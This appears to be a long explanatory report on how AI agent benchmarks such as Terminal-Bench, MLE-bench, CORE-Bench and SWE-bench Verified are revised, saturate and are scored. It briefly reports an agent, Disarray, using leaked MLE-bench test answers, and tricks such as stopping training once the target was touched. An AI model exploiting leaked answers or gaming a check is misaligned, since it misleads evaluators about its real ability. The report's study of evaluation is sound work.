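The Terminal-Bench team counts a task as saturated only when every model in the latest generation, including the smaller ones, solves it five times out of five. This rule can keep tasks in the suite that barely separate the models. If ten models each had a 98% chance of solving a task on any attempt, the chance of 50 successes in a row would be 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the task would usually stay.

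The team also fixed 19 tasks (Snorkel AI counts 20), changing instructions, environments and verifiers. It gave every task the same eight-hour limit. It set the new limits on time, memory and processing power using a method from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Testers first run the tasks with far more resources than they should need, then look for a lower setting that leaves the scores unchanged.

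When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with six different resource settings, scores were 6 points higher under the most generous setting than under the tightest, according to ZenML's *Infrastructure Noise in Agentic Coding Evaluations* (2026). Up to three times the specified resources, the increase mostly prevented crashes unrelated to the agent's ability. Beyond that, agents began to solve tasks they had failed before. Generous limits therefore remove a source of noise, but they also change what the test measures, because an agent can succeed with a slow or wasteful approach.

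The revision changed some models' scores much more than others. Fable 5 rose by 10.7 points, while Opus 4.8 rose by 2.5 and Sonnet 5 fell by 2.2. Grok 4.5's drop of 5.4 points is hard to interpret because its harness also changed, from Cursor's to xAI's.

Removing tasks explains less than half of Fable 5's gain. Its 33.8% on version 3.0 was equivalent to 25 of the 74 tasks. Even if it had failed all eight of the removed tasks, those 25 would be 37.9% of the remaining 66. The other 6.6 points must come from the repairs, the larger limits or differences between runs. Snorkel AI gives a margin of 3.8 points for run-to-run variation in Fable 5's score on 4.0.

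### Rerun, regrade or reuse

With version 4.0, the team adopted a numbering scheme from software development. A version such as 4.1.0 has three numbers, and testers can see what to do with their old results from which number changed.

| Number that changes | What the team altered | What testers should do |
|---|---|---|
| First (4.0.0 to 5.0.0) | Tasks, instructions, tools or resources | Run the agents again |
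| Second (4.0.0 to 4.1.0) | Only the verifiers | Grade the saved work again |
| Third (4.0.0 to 4.0.1) | Documentation or other details that don't affect scores | Keep the old scores |

The August release was numbered 4.0 rather than 3.1 because it changed the task set and the resources. Since version 3.0, the harness has saved the agent's files, so testers can regrade old work. Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0 Benchmark* describes version 4.1 as the same 66 tasks with updated verifiers, so results from 4.0 need only regrading. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 64.8% on 4.0 and 65.8% on 4.1, a small change compared with those from earlier revisions.

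The version numbering scheme doesn't indicate how much scores will change. Versions 3.0 and 4.0 both changed the first number, but 3.0 lowered Opus 4.8's score by 57.8 points, while 4.0 raised it by 2.5. Older versions were also numbered under different rules. Version 2.1 changed instructions and resources, so it would be 3.0 under the current rules.

### Is continuous revision worth the loss of comparability?

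The team argues that building a benchmark from scratch is so difficult that maintaining an existing one makes more sense. It compares benchmarks to software, which always contains bugs. The record supports that comparison, since almost a third of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 had faults despite extensive checks, and impossible tasks still got into 3.0. The faults that users reported and the team's fixes are public, whereas OpenAI didn't publish its list of the SWE-bench tasks it judged faulty.

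But rerunning the models is expensive. Snorkel AI's October leaderboard for 4.0 gives costs for 22 of its 23 models, totaling about $80,000. Testers also have little reason to pay to rerun old models. The oldest model on that leaderboard is Opus 4.8, from 28 May 2026, so its scores can't be used to measure progress during 2025.

Removing saturated tasks also affects any trend, because it lowers models' scores. Suppose a model solves 25 of 74 tasks, including two that every model now solves. Removing those two lowers its score from 33.8% to 31.9% (23 of 72), although its ability hasn't changed. If the team keeps removing easy tasks and adding hard ones, the best score could stay near 50% for years while agents improve rapidly.

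Tracking progress within one version avoids this problem. On version 4.0, Anthropic's best score in Claude Code rose from 44.5% for Fable 5, released in June 2026, to 64.8% for Opus 5.5, released in September. Scores on the same version can still vary with who runs the test. In November, Snorkel AI listed Kimi K3.1 Pro at 60.9% on version 4.0, while Artificial Analysis had measured 67.2%. Shaw advises developers to cite the exact version and compare scores only on that version's leaderboard.

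The team could also keep an old version unchanged and run new models on it, but this works only while the best models still have room to improve on that version. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5 by only 3.6 points on version 2.1, where it scored 87.4%, but by 13.7 points on 4.0. Continuous revision is clearly better than leaving a saturated suite alone for choosing between current models. Measuring progress over several years requires each new version to overlap with the last one, as 3.0 did, while scores on the older version still differ enough to distinguish the models.

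### Terminal-Bench Challenges, with one project each

In June 2026, the team also released three Challenges, each a benchmark consisting of a single large project (Terminal-Bench, 2026). The team estimates that each would take a group of experts months, although it didn't time anyone doing the work. An attempt takes days and costs more than $1,000.

The agent receives a short description and the full set of tests at the start, whereas in the ordinary tasks it does not see the full tests at the start. It has no limit on time or computing resources, and several agents may work together, but people may not help. The score depends on the project and can include speed as well as correctness, so an agent can get credit for partial progress.

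The first attempts lasted 12 hours each:

- **Rust compiler:** The agent has to make the compiler for the programming language Rust work faster, measured on 52 real software packages. Claude Opus 4.8, running in Claude Code, found no significant improvement, and some of its changes made the compiler slower.
- **Inference engine:** The agent has to write a program that runs Kimi 2.5, a large language model, in a single file of less than 25 kilobytes. Opus 4.8 spent its time trying to match the output of an existing program. It came close but didn't pass the correctness check, and it never started on speed.
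- **Graphics renderer:** The agent has to write software that draws 3D graphics without a browser or a graphics processor. Fable 5, in a harness called Devin, passed 96.4% of the tests for the older version of the graphics standard, WebGL, but only 20.5% for the newer one.

These results can't be averaged into a pass rate, as results from the other suites can, and a single attempt doesn't show how much was luck. Without limits on resources, a higher score may also reflect a larger budget. The logs are more informative than the scores about why the agents failed. After some hours, agents stopped making progress but were unwilling to delete large parts of their code and try another design. They also kept running the full set of tests, which could take more than 20 minutes, when a few tests of the latest change would have been enough.

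## What do research-engineering tasks add, and have they lasted longer?

Research engineering is the practical work of AI research, such as training models, running experiments and getting other people's code to work. Benchmark tasks in this area can take a skilled person hours or days. Many also have a score that can keep rising, so testers can measure how much an agent gains from extra time or money.

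The longer tasks haven't clearly made the benchmarks last longer. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 33% to 81% in eighteen months. On the hardest level of CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results, it rose from 21% to 95% in fifteen months. On MLE-bench, it rose from 17% to 61% in sixteen months.

### Kaggle competitions and their medals

Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *MLE-bench*, assembled 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate predictive model. In one competition, from 2013, the aim is to recognise the calls of right whales in audio recordings. The agent gets the data and the rules, has 24 hours to train models, and submits a file of predictions. The verifier scores the predictions and compares the result with the competition's human leaderboard. Kaggle's rules then decide whether it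 would have earned a medal:

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 99 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
| 100–249 | Top 40% | Top 20% | Top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | Top 100 teams | Top 50 teams | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Top 10% | Top 5% | Top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

The main score is the share of competitions in which the agent wins any medal.

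This is only a loose comparison with people. Kaggle doesn't release its test answers, so Chan and colleagues split each public training set into new training and test sets. Agents and people were therefore scored on different data. Human teams also usually had weeks or months to work, while a 2026 agent can use methods that nobody had in 2013.

In October 2024, o1-preview won medals in 16.9% of the MLE-bench competitions using AIDE, a harness that repeatedly revises and tests the programs it writes. *AIDE* (2025) describes this as nearly four times the result of OpenHands, another harness, but OpenHands was running a different model, GPT-4o. The leaderboard on OpenAI's *MLE-bench* page lists GPT-4o at 8.6% with AIDE and 4.9% with OpenHands, so the harness made less than a twofold difference when the model was the same.

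By February 2026, Disarray led that leaderboard with 77.8%. OpenAI marks the score because Disarray's developers acknowledged that their agent used leaked test answers. OpenAI lists four competitions whose files give away answers. Counting all four as failures would lower Disarray's score to 72.4%, still well above the best unmarked score of 61.3%. The known leaks therefore don't explain its lead, although there may be unreported ones.

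OpenAI lists faults in 11 MLE-bench competitions. Five of them are in MLE-bench Lite, a selection of 22 competitions that is cheaper to run. In three of these five, the top and median human scores are so close that a tiny improvement can decide a medal. OpenAI postponed the repairs to a planned second version so that existing results would stay comparable, and researchers have kept using the first. *EurekAgent* (2026) reports medals in 85.7% of a selection from Lite, but the selection had only seven competitions, each run once, and six earned medals.

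MLE-bench covers only part of research work. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own AI engineering benchmark gives o1-preview top marks*, OpenAI acknowledges that the benchmark's tasks have clearly defined problems, clean data and simple measures of success, which real research often lacks.

### How much do people and agents gain from more time?

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, released RE-Bench in November 2024 to compare agents with human experts directly. In its seven environments, the agent or person has to:

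- make a program for graphics chips run faster
- speed up a script that fine-tunes a language model
- repair a model whose embeddings, its numerical representations of words, are scrambled
- predict the best settings for a large training run from small experiments
- build a language model without using certain common operations
- train GPT-2 to answer questions by reinforcement learning
- write a harness that solves programming problems in Rust

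Each environment has its own scale, such as running time or prediction error, so METR converts the results to a normalised score:

normalised score = (result − starting result) / (reference result − starting result)

The starting solution scores 0, and a strong solution by METR scores 1. Better solutions score above 1, so there is no fixed maximum.

For RE-Bench, METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per environment, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent. The 32-hour human figure reflects the best of several eight-hour attempts, so it may understate what one person could do in 32 hours. Some of the tasks METR later used to measure time horizons came from RE-Bench.

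OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, without the original code. Each paper has a rubric, which OpenAI wrote with the paper's authors, that divides the work into small requirements. The rubrics contain 8,316 requirements in total, covering the code, whether it runs, and whether the results match the paper's. A language model grades each requirement, and the score is a weighted average of the grades, so an agent gets credit for partial work.

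Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best initial score, 21.0%. On three of the papers, o1 was ahead of machine-learning PhDs in the early hours, but the PhDs' best of three attempts reached 41.4% after 48 hours, while o1 reached 26.6%. METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) cites both suites as evidence that agents do better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. A single score is therefore not enough to compare them.

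### How CORE-Bench went from 21% to 95%

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents could reproduce published results using the original code and data. This is often difficult because old code may need software that has since changed. In a 2022 challenge, volunteers fully reproduced only 18 of 28 machine-learning papers that came with code and data.

The suite uses 90 papers from computer science, medicine and the social sciences. They come from CodeOcean, a website where researchers publish code that others can run. Siegel and colleagues checked that each paper's code worked and finished within 45 minutes, then wrote questions about its output, such as the accuracy of a model or the label on a graph. The agent must answer every question about a paper correctly to pass.

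Each paper appears at three levels of difficulty. On Easy, the agent gets the output and only has to find the answers. On Medium, it gets instructions and a file that sets up the right software. On Hard, it has the code, the data and a general description, and has to install the software and work out what to run. The first agents reached 60% on Easy and 21% on Hard.

Some programs give slightly different results on each run, so Siegel and colleagues ran each one three times and accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval:

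mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/3)

Here s is the standard deviation of the three results, and t is 4.30 for three runs. If all three results are identical, s is zero and the interval has no width, so an agent could fail because its answer differed in a distant decimal place. Answers varied between runs for only 17 of the 181 questions, so this was a risk for many of the other 164.

Nobody noticed such errors while agents were failing at earlier steps. They became apparent in late 2025, when the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran several Claude models in Claude Code instead of the benchmark's own harness, CORE-Agent. The scores are from the official leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, and a December post by the benchmark's maintainers, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*.

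| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

Opus 4.5 scored 9 points lower than the older Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, but 36 points higher in Claude Code. A trend line through these two models would fall or rise depending on the harness. The maintainers suggest that Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may hold stronger models back.

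The maintainers then checked the remaining failures by hand. They accepted answers that the verifier had wrongly rejected and removed a task whose data was no longer online. These corrections raised Opus 4.5's score from 78% to 95%, and the maintainers declared the benchmark solved. The model had started at 42%, and the entire gain came from changes to the harness and the grading.

### What could researchers still learn from it?

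*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues against replacing a benchmark as soon as its scores saturate. It uses CORE-Bench Hard to look for differences between agents with similar pass rates.

They began by checking records of agents' runs, partly with language models and partly by hand. Of the 45 tasks, 15 had errors and 20 allowed shortcuts. Four had both, so more than two-thirds of the tasks had some fault. In one task, the agent had to reproduce a graph and name its blue line. It could guess the name without running the paper's code, because the plotting software assigns colours in a standard order. In another, the agent had to give the highest value on an axis, but the stored answer was the lowest.

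Nadgir and colleagues removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added 10 to make a 39-task suite called CORE-Bench v1.1. The best of their 20 agent configurations solved every task, and several others missed just one. The shortcuts the team had found therefore don't fully explain the saturation.

CORE-Bench OOD ("out of distribution") was built to test whether the agents had become too specialised. It has 19 tasks, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. Twelve configurations of Codex averaged 91% on it, compared with 94% on v1.1. The difference amounts to less than one task, which is good evidence that the skill transfers to other fields. The scores may be slightly too high, though, because the last round of repairs focused on tasks that agents had failed, which removes unfair failures but could miss undeserved passes.

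**Cost** still separated the agents clearly. GPT-5.3-Codex and a high-effort version of GPT-5.4 both scored 97.4%, but GPT-5.3-Codex cost about 60% less.

**Reliability** was harder to measure. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents five more times each and asked how confident they were in their answers. The agents passed 93% of the time but gave an average confidence of 32%. None of them distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. More accurate agents were also more consistent between runs, but near the maximum score this is partly because high accuracy leaves little room for runs to differ. If an agent has an 85% chance of solving each task, two runs will agree on about 75% of the tasks, and with a 97% chance they will agree on 94%.

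The harness made a large difference to scores. GPT-5.4 scored 94.9% in Codex but 51.3% in CORE-Agent, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent and 92.3% in Claude Code. But CORE-Agent had five hours per task, and the other harnesses had 45 minutes. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in one of them Opus 4.6 had already computed the right answer. The time limit may explain most of Opus 4.6's lower score there. It can't explain GPT-5.4's results, because GPT-5.4 scored lower in the harness that gave it more time.

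Nadgir and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both CORE-Agent and OpenCode, a third-party harness, but solved 12 of the 39 tasks in only one of the two. They conclude that the harness changes which tasks a model can solve. But if failures fell at random, two runs with this score would differ on about 11 tasks (2 × 0.821 × 0.179, or 29%). Repeating the runs in each harness would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

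In the records, agents succeeded 95% of the time when they made a targeted repair to a paper's code and 68% of the time when they rewrote it from scratch. Agents often rewrite code only after a repair has failed, so this gap doesn't prove that rewriting is a worse method.

### Did agents save people time?

In the last part of the study, five coauthors tried to reproduce results from 20 papers that weren't in CORE-Bench. Nadgir and colleagues randomly assigned each person five papers to attempt alone and five with GPT-5.4 in Codex. Participants took 2.11 times as long when working alone as they did with the agent. The real difference was probably larger, because five of the 25 unaided sessions hit the three-hour limit and none of the sessions with the agent did.

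In 19 of those 25 sessions, the agent did all the work after a person had started it, so the experiment is better evidence about delegating to an agent than about collaborating with one. The participants valued the agent most for setting up software and running code. They had also written the study and knew when they had an agent, which could have affected how they worked. The study measured how quickly they finished but had no independently verified results to check their work against.

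### Does retiring a saturated suite discard information?

Nadgir and colleagues are right that agents with similar scores can still differ in useful ways. Their case is strongest for cost, because comparing two agents on price is fair when both can do the work. In a July note on ways to score agents, METR (2026) describes fixing a target score and finding the lowest spending that reaches it. Researchers often use this measure to track falling prices, but it can't be calculated for models that can't reach the target. A saturated suite suits this measure because several models can reach a high target.

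Their evidence for keeping the old tasks as a test of ability is weaker. The new fields and the experiment with people both required new tasks, and many of the original tasks had to be repaired or removed. Like Terminal-Bench 2.1, v1.1 leaves too little room to measure further progress. Developers can still run a retired suite to compare costs and harnesses while they use a harder one to measure progress.

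### The expenditure horizon

Another way to avoid a maximum score is to give agents a problem whose best solution people are still improving. METR used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR (2026) had pointed out in April that a history of records like this gives a rough idea of how much human effort each improvement takes.

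The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. Below it, the agent achieves more for the money, and above it, the person does. If a(x) is the agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars, and people need c dollars for each 1%, the horizon x* is where the two are equal:

a(x*) = x* / c

To estimate c, METR asked two leading contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours and produced a combined 9.8% improvement, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each record from its code and discussion. The model estimated about 10 hours per 1%, which METR multiplied by 1.58 because the model had underestimated the effort behind the six records. This gave 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

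The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that both methods gave roughly 16 hours, but they aren't independent, since METR adjusted one using the other. The true time could also be much higher, because METR left out about 500 further hours that one contributor spent thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over his 18 records, that adds about 28 hours each, more than the 24-hour average reported for the six.

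METR then started six models from record 78, which had a training time of 85.56 seconds, and budgeted up to $10,000 per run for the model and its experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons were $0. The other four models, including GPT-5.2, had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest horizon, and its final solution was about 1.5% faster than the starting point, compared with about 1% for GPT-5.5.

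The dollar figures depend heavily on the estimate of human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Increasing the human cost tenfold makes Opus 4.8's horizon 120 times as long, and the ranking of the two models reverses at the lowest cost. The measured speed-ups are much more reliable than the horizons calculated from them.

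Some of those speed-ups also had little practical use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but rejected tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model touched the target. Many other changes were small adjustments to settings, which he thought less useful for other models. METR concludes that agents working alone had contributed little compared with the roughly $250,000 of human effort behind the contest. METR didn't test people and agents working together, and The Decoder notes that it left out newer models such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

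A contest with no maximum score still needs new starting points. METR discarded earlier runs that started from record 12 because the models already knew some of the later improvements. Starting from more recent records avoids this problem, but those records increasingly include work by other agents, which leaves fewer easy gains. The horizon also depends on agents running out of ideas sooner than people do. If that changes, the two curves will no longer cross, and METR proposes measuring what agents spend on each further 1% improvement instead.

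## What does the replacement of benchmarks do to a trend line?

Replacing a benchmark can make steady progress look like a slowdown followed by a collapse. The table shows a hypothetical case in which the best agent gains one logit every half-year and the new benchmark is four logits harder than the old one. The logit of a pass rate p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of the odds of success. A pass rate of 50% has a logit of 0, and each additional logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

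| Years since the start | Old suite | Change | Successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | — | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 12% | +7 points | 0.2% |
| 1 | 27% | +15 | 0.7% |
| 1.5 | 50% | +23 | 2% |
| 2 | 73% | +23 | 5% |
| 2.5 | 88% | +15 | 12% |
| 3 | 95% | +7 | 27% |
| 3.5 | 98% | +3 | 50% |

Scores on the old suite rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, even though ability rises at a steady rate. If the maintainers switch suites after two and a half years, the best score falls from 88% to 12% even though the agent has not changed. Scores on the new suite then rise slowly at first, as they did on the old one.

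Running the same agent on both suites measures the size of the break. An agent that scores 88% on the old suite and 12% on its successor has logits of 2 and −2, so the successor is four logits harder. The correction is less exact in practice because real suites mix easy and hard tasks, which makes their curves rise more gradually.

### Other breaks in the line

The successor column includes scores for the oldest agents, but developers rarely pay to run old models on new tasks. Even if they did, the first two agents would probably both score zero on a suite of 100 tasks, so their scores wouldn't show the progress between them.

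Changes to the test conditions can also look like progress. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 79.6% on OSWorld for Claude Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic listed the same model at 85.4%, after fixing a bug in its zoom tool and raising the output limit per turn from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. The newer Claude Mythos 5 scored 85.0%, which is 5.4 points above Mythos Preview's April score but 0.4 points below its score in the rerun.

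Harnesses change between submissions too. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) analysed 134 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Three came from one agent, EPAM AI/Run, all with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. They solved 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks, a rise of 23 percentage points. Some of that rise may come from the model, because Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024. More than half of the submissions didn't have a single usable model label, so nobody can separate the effects of the harness and the model across the whole leaderboard.

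Faulty tasks make the trend line level off early. If a fifth of the tasks reject every solution, the last three scores on the old suite become 70%, 76% and 79%. A reader who assumed that 100% was possible would conclude that agents had stalled with about a fifth of the tasks unsolved.

A new benchmark's first scores depend on its designers as well as on the models. El Filali and Bedar recommend that the best models score between 0.1% and 10% at first. They cite Ofir Press of SWE-bench, who suggests questions so hard that models could become three times better and still score zero. If designers pick tasks that current models fail, they include some that the models failed by bad luck. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 200 tasks, and the designers keep the 100 or so that it failed in one run. Its score on those tasks is zero, but it would solve about 50 of them in a second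 run. Broken tasks are also more likely to be kept, since every model fails them.

### How often can a result be compared with the last one?

Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, looked at 57 model cards, the reports developers publish with new models, covering flagship models from seven developers between 2024 and 2026. For each agent result, they checked whether the developer's previous flagship card had one from the same benchmark, version, subset and harness. Only about a third of the results on a card could be compared with the previous card.

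So most of these results can't extend even one developer's own trend line. A benchmark that appears on a card for the first time also has no earlier score to compare with, so developers aren't necessarily dropping two-thirds of their benchmarks each time. The data may also have gaps. Dong and colleagues date the last flagship card with a SWE-bench Verified score to April 2026, but Anthropic's June card lists scores of 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5 and 95% for Claude Fable 5.

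Researchers usually respond to a saturated benchmark suite by replacing it with a harder one. Dong and colleagues argue that saturation is often due more to the scoring than to the tasks. Pass/fail results contain too little information to distinguish similar agents, and they give no credit for doing better than the reference solution.

### Ties at the top of the leaderboard

In September 2024, the ten best agents on SWE-bench Verified were spread over 19.2 points. By September 2026, the top ten were within 3.6 points. To group agents that the benchmark can't distinguish, Dong and colleagues went down each ranking and started a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. The 2024 top ten formed three tiers, and the 2026 top ten formed one. The 2026 result is fragile, since the top ten split into two tiers in 59% of resamples of the tasks. The ties between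 neighbours in the ranking are much more certain, because the test can usually detect a difference of about 6.3 points and the largest gap between neighbours was 1.4.

Liu and colleagues reached a similar result with a different test. All of their top ten solved the same 285 tasks, and all of them failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks could affect the order. To compare two agents, they counted the tasks that only the first solved, b, and the tasks that only the second solved, c. The difference is significant at the 95% level when roughly

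|b − c| ≥ 1.96 × √(b + c)

In the top thirty, the results of neighbouring entries typically differed on 61 tasks, so one entry would have to lead the other by at least 16 tasks, or about 3 points, to pass the test. The typical lead was one task, and none of the 29 neighbouring pairs passed.

A larger suite of the same kind would do little to help tell leading agents apart. When two of them differed, the stronger usually solved about 93.5% of the tasks that the weaker solved, compared with 77.4% if their successes had been unrelated. On most extra tasks, therefore, both agents would succeed or both would fail. Liu and colleagues estimate that distinguishing a typical pair near the top would take about 26,000 tasks.

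Removing the easy tasks doesn't help separate the agents either. Liu and colleagues rescored the top thirty on the 209 tasks that at least one of the top twenty solved and at least one failed. The spread of scores grew from 8.8 points to 18.7, but the test still couldn't separate any neighbouring pair. A maintainer who retires solved tasks can therefore make a chart steeper and more varied without adding any information about the order of the agents.

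The two papers disagree about the number of groups. Liu and colleagues divide the top thirty into three, or into two after a stricter correction for making many comparisons, while Dong and colleagues put 23 of their thirty in the first tier. Both used the same leaderboard, so their agreement about neighbouring agents isn't independent confirmation. A tie means that one run each on 500 tasks isn't enough to tell two agents apart, not that they are equally good.

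### How many passing patches are wrong?

Errors in the tests make the order at the top even less certain. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and ran them on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the top thirty agents.

GPT-5 helped build the tests in two stages. First, it wrote tests for code that the human fix affected but the existing tests never ran. Then it wrote deliberately wrong patches that still passed, and added tests to catch them.

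One Django task involves passing a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first. The original test used a password that was already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. They failed a new test that used other kinds of value, such as a number.

The stricter tests rejected 2,184 patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. Yu and colleagues examined 100 of the rejected patches by hand and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. A trial on 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks lowered scores by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than the 14.6 on Verified, so a harder suite doesn't necessarily have better tests.

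Stricter tests can also reject correct patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the human fix, and they corrected those tests. The 10.6% they report as a false-negative rate is the share of tasks with an unfair test, not the share of correct patches that the tests reject. Leaving out those 53 tasks reduces the number of rejected patches to 1,683, about 15% of the total. So the original scores were too high, though the exact amount depends on how much an agent should infer from the issue.

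Yu and colleagues take the changes in rank as a sign that the leaderboard's order was wrong. Dong and colleagues tested this by deleting the same share of each agent's passes at random. The stricter tests reversed eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs that hadn't been tied, and random deletion also reversed about eight. The new order of neighbours is therefore no more reliable than the old one. The stricter tests did, however, reduce the first tier from 23 agents to five.

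For a trend line, the average error matters less than whether it changes over time. If a fifth of passing patches are incorrect every year, the line is too high but has roughly the right shape. If a larger share of newer agents' passing patches are incorrect, the line is also too steep. Among the top thirty agents, the share of passing patches that failed the stricter tests ranged from 10.8% to 23.2%, so applying the same correction to every score would probably be wrong.

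### Credit for beating the reference

Dong and colleagues illustrate their second complaint with ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests in which better solutions earn more points. Its official score separates the top ten models into three tiers. When Dong and colleagues regraded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, the top five models each passed 39 of the 40 contests and all ten fell into one tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, and the pass/fail score did not measure by how much.

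A higher pass mark would separate the best models, but the older ones would drop out of the comparison. The table compares 46 models released by the end of 2025 with 95 later ones.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models that score zero on every task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Match the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
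| Pass mark chosen to separate earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Partial credit, up to the median human | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score with credit above the median human | 2 | 3 | 0% |

The problem from the worked example also occurs in real data. A chart that used the contest winner's score as the pass mark would show almost no progress before 2026. The graded score can measure progress in both periods without a new suite. Many of the later models' release dates are reconstructed, but among the 32 models with verifiable dates, the graded score still gives three tiers, while the median-human pass mark gives one.

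The graded score compares a measured result J, such as a running time, with two fixed points called anchors. J_base is a baseline and J_ref is a reference, such as an expert's result:

s = G × min(3, max(0, ln(J / J_base) / ln(J_ref / J_base)))

G is 1 if the result is valid and 0 if it isn't. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and no task can score more than 3. The suite's score is the average of its task scores.

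Suppose the task is to speed up a database query that takes 40 seconds, and an expert has reduced it to 20. An agent that gets it down to 10 seconds scores ln(10/40) / ln(20/40), which is 2.

| Agent's result | Pass/fail at 20 seconds | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 seconds | Fail | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | Pass | 1 |
| 10 seconds | Pass | 2 |
| 5 seconds | Pass | 3 |
| 2 seconds | Pass | 3 (4.3 without the limit) |
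| 2 seconds, but with wrong results | Fail | 0 |

The logarithm gives the same credit each time an agent halves the running time. The limit of 3 prevents one task from dominating the average. Without it, this could easily happen when the expert barely improved on the baseline, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. In SWE-fficiency, a suite about speeding up software, one expert's solution was only 1.001 times as fast as the original. Without the limit, that task would have accounted for a third of the total score.

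Dong and colleagues propose freezing the anchors and giving them a date, so that later versions of a benchmark can use the same scale. Since computers get faster, testers would rerun the baseline and reference programs on the same machine as the agents. If a new machine halves every running time in the example, the three times become 20, 10 and 5 seconds, and the agent still scores 2.

However, new tasks need new anchors, and a stronger expert would lower every agent's score, so some agents still have to run on both versions. Dong and colleagues simulated a replacement by treating half of ALE-Bench as the old version and a harder half as the new one. Rerunning only three agents came within 1–3 points of the accuracy of rerunning all the old models.

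### Where does graded credit not help?

Graded credit mainly helps when many runs beat the reference. In METR's tasks, only 3.7% of runs did. On MLE-bench, medals separated the top ten into four tiers, but the graded score separated them into only three because a few extreme results had a large effect on it. On SWE-fficiency, pass/fail and graded credit both gave four tiers.

This method also needs tests that measure a quantity. Dong and colleagues found that 18 of the 89 tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 calculate a quantity, such as a running time, and then reduce it to pass or fail. They found no such tests in samples of 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench. Most bug fixes either work or don't, so the method can't extend the SWE-bench trend unless somebody rewrites the tasks.

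Even on suitable tasks, the gain from graded credit can be modest. Dong and colleagues reran 13 of the Terminal-Bench tasks with four models, three times each. Pass/fail couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On one task, speeding up a financial calculation, all three always passed, but Opus 5's typical solution was 10.9 times as fast as the original and the others' were 1.3 times as fast. Over all the tasks, graded credit separated only one more pair of models than pass/fail did, and that difference disappeared when they counted only the passing runs.

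### Why 76–80% and 93.9% can both be right

In April 2026, the ten best entries on the official SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scored 76–80%. That month, Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five runs.

The two figures differ mainly because they cover different models. When Liu and colleagues downloaded the leaderboard in July 2026, all its entries were from 2023 to 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to a limited group of partners, wasn't among them.

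Test conditions explain a smaller part. In February, the SWE-bench team ran current models with the same harness and prompt. According to Willison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.6% in that run, 5.2 points below the 80.8% that Anthropic reports. By Anthropic's figures, Mythos Preview scores 13.1 points higher than Opus 4.6.

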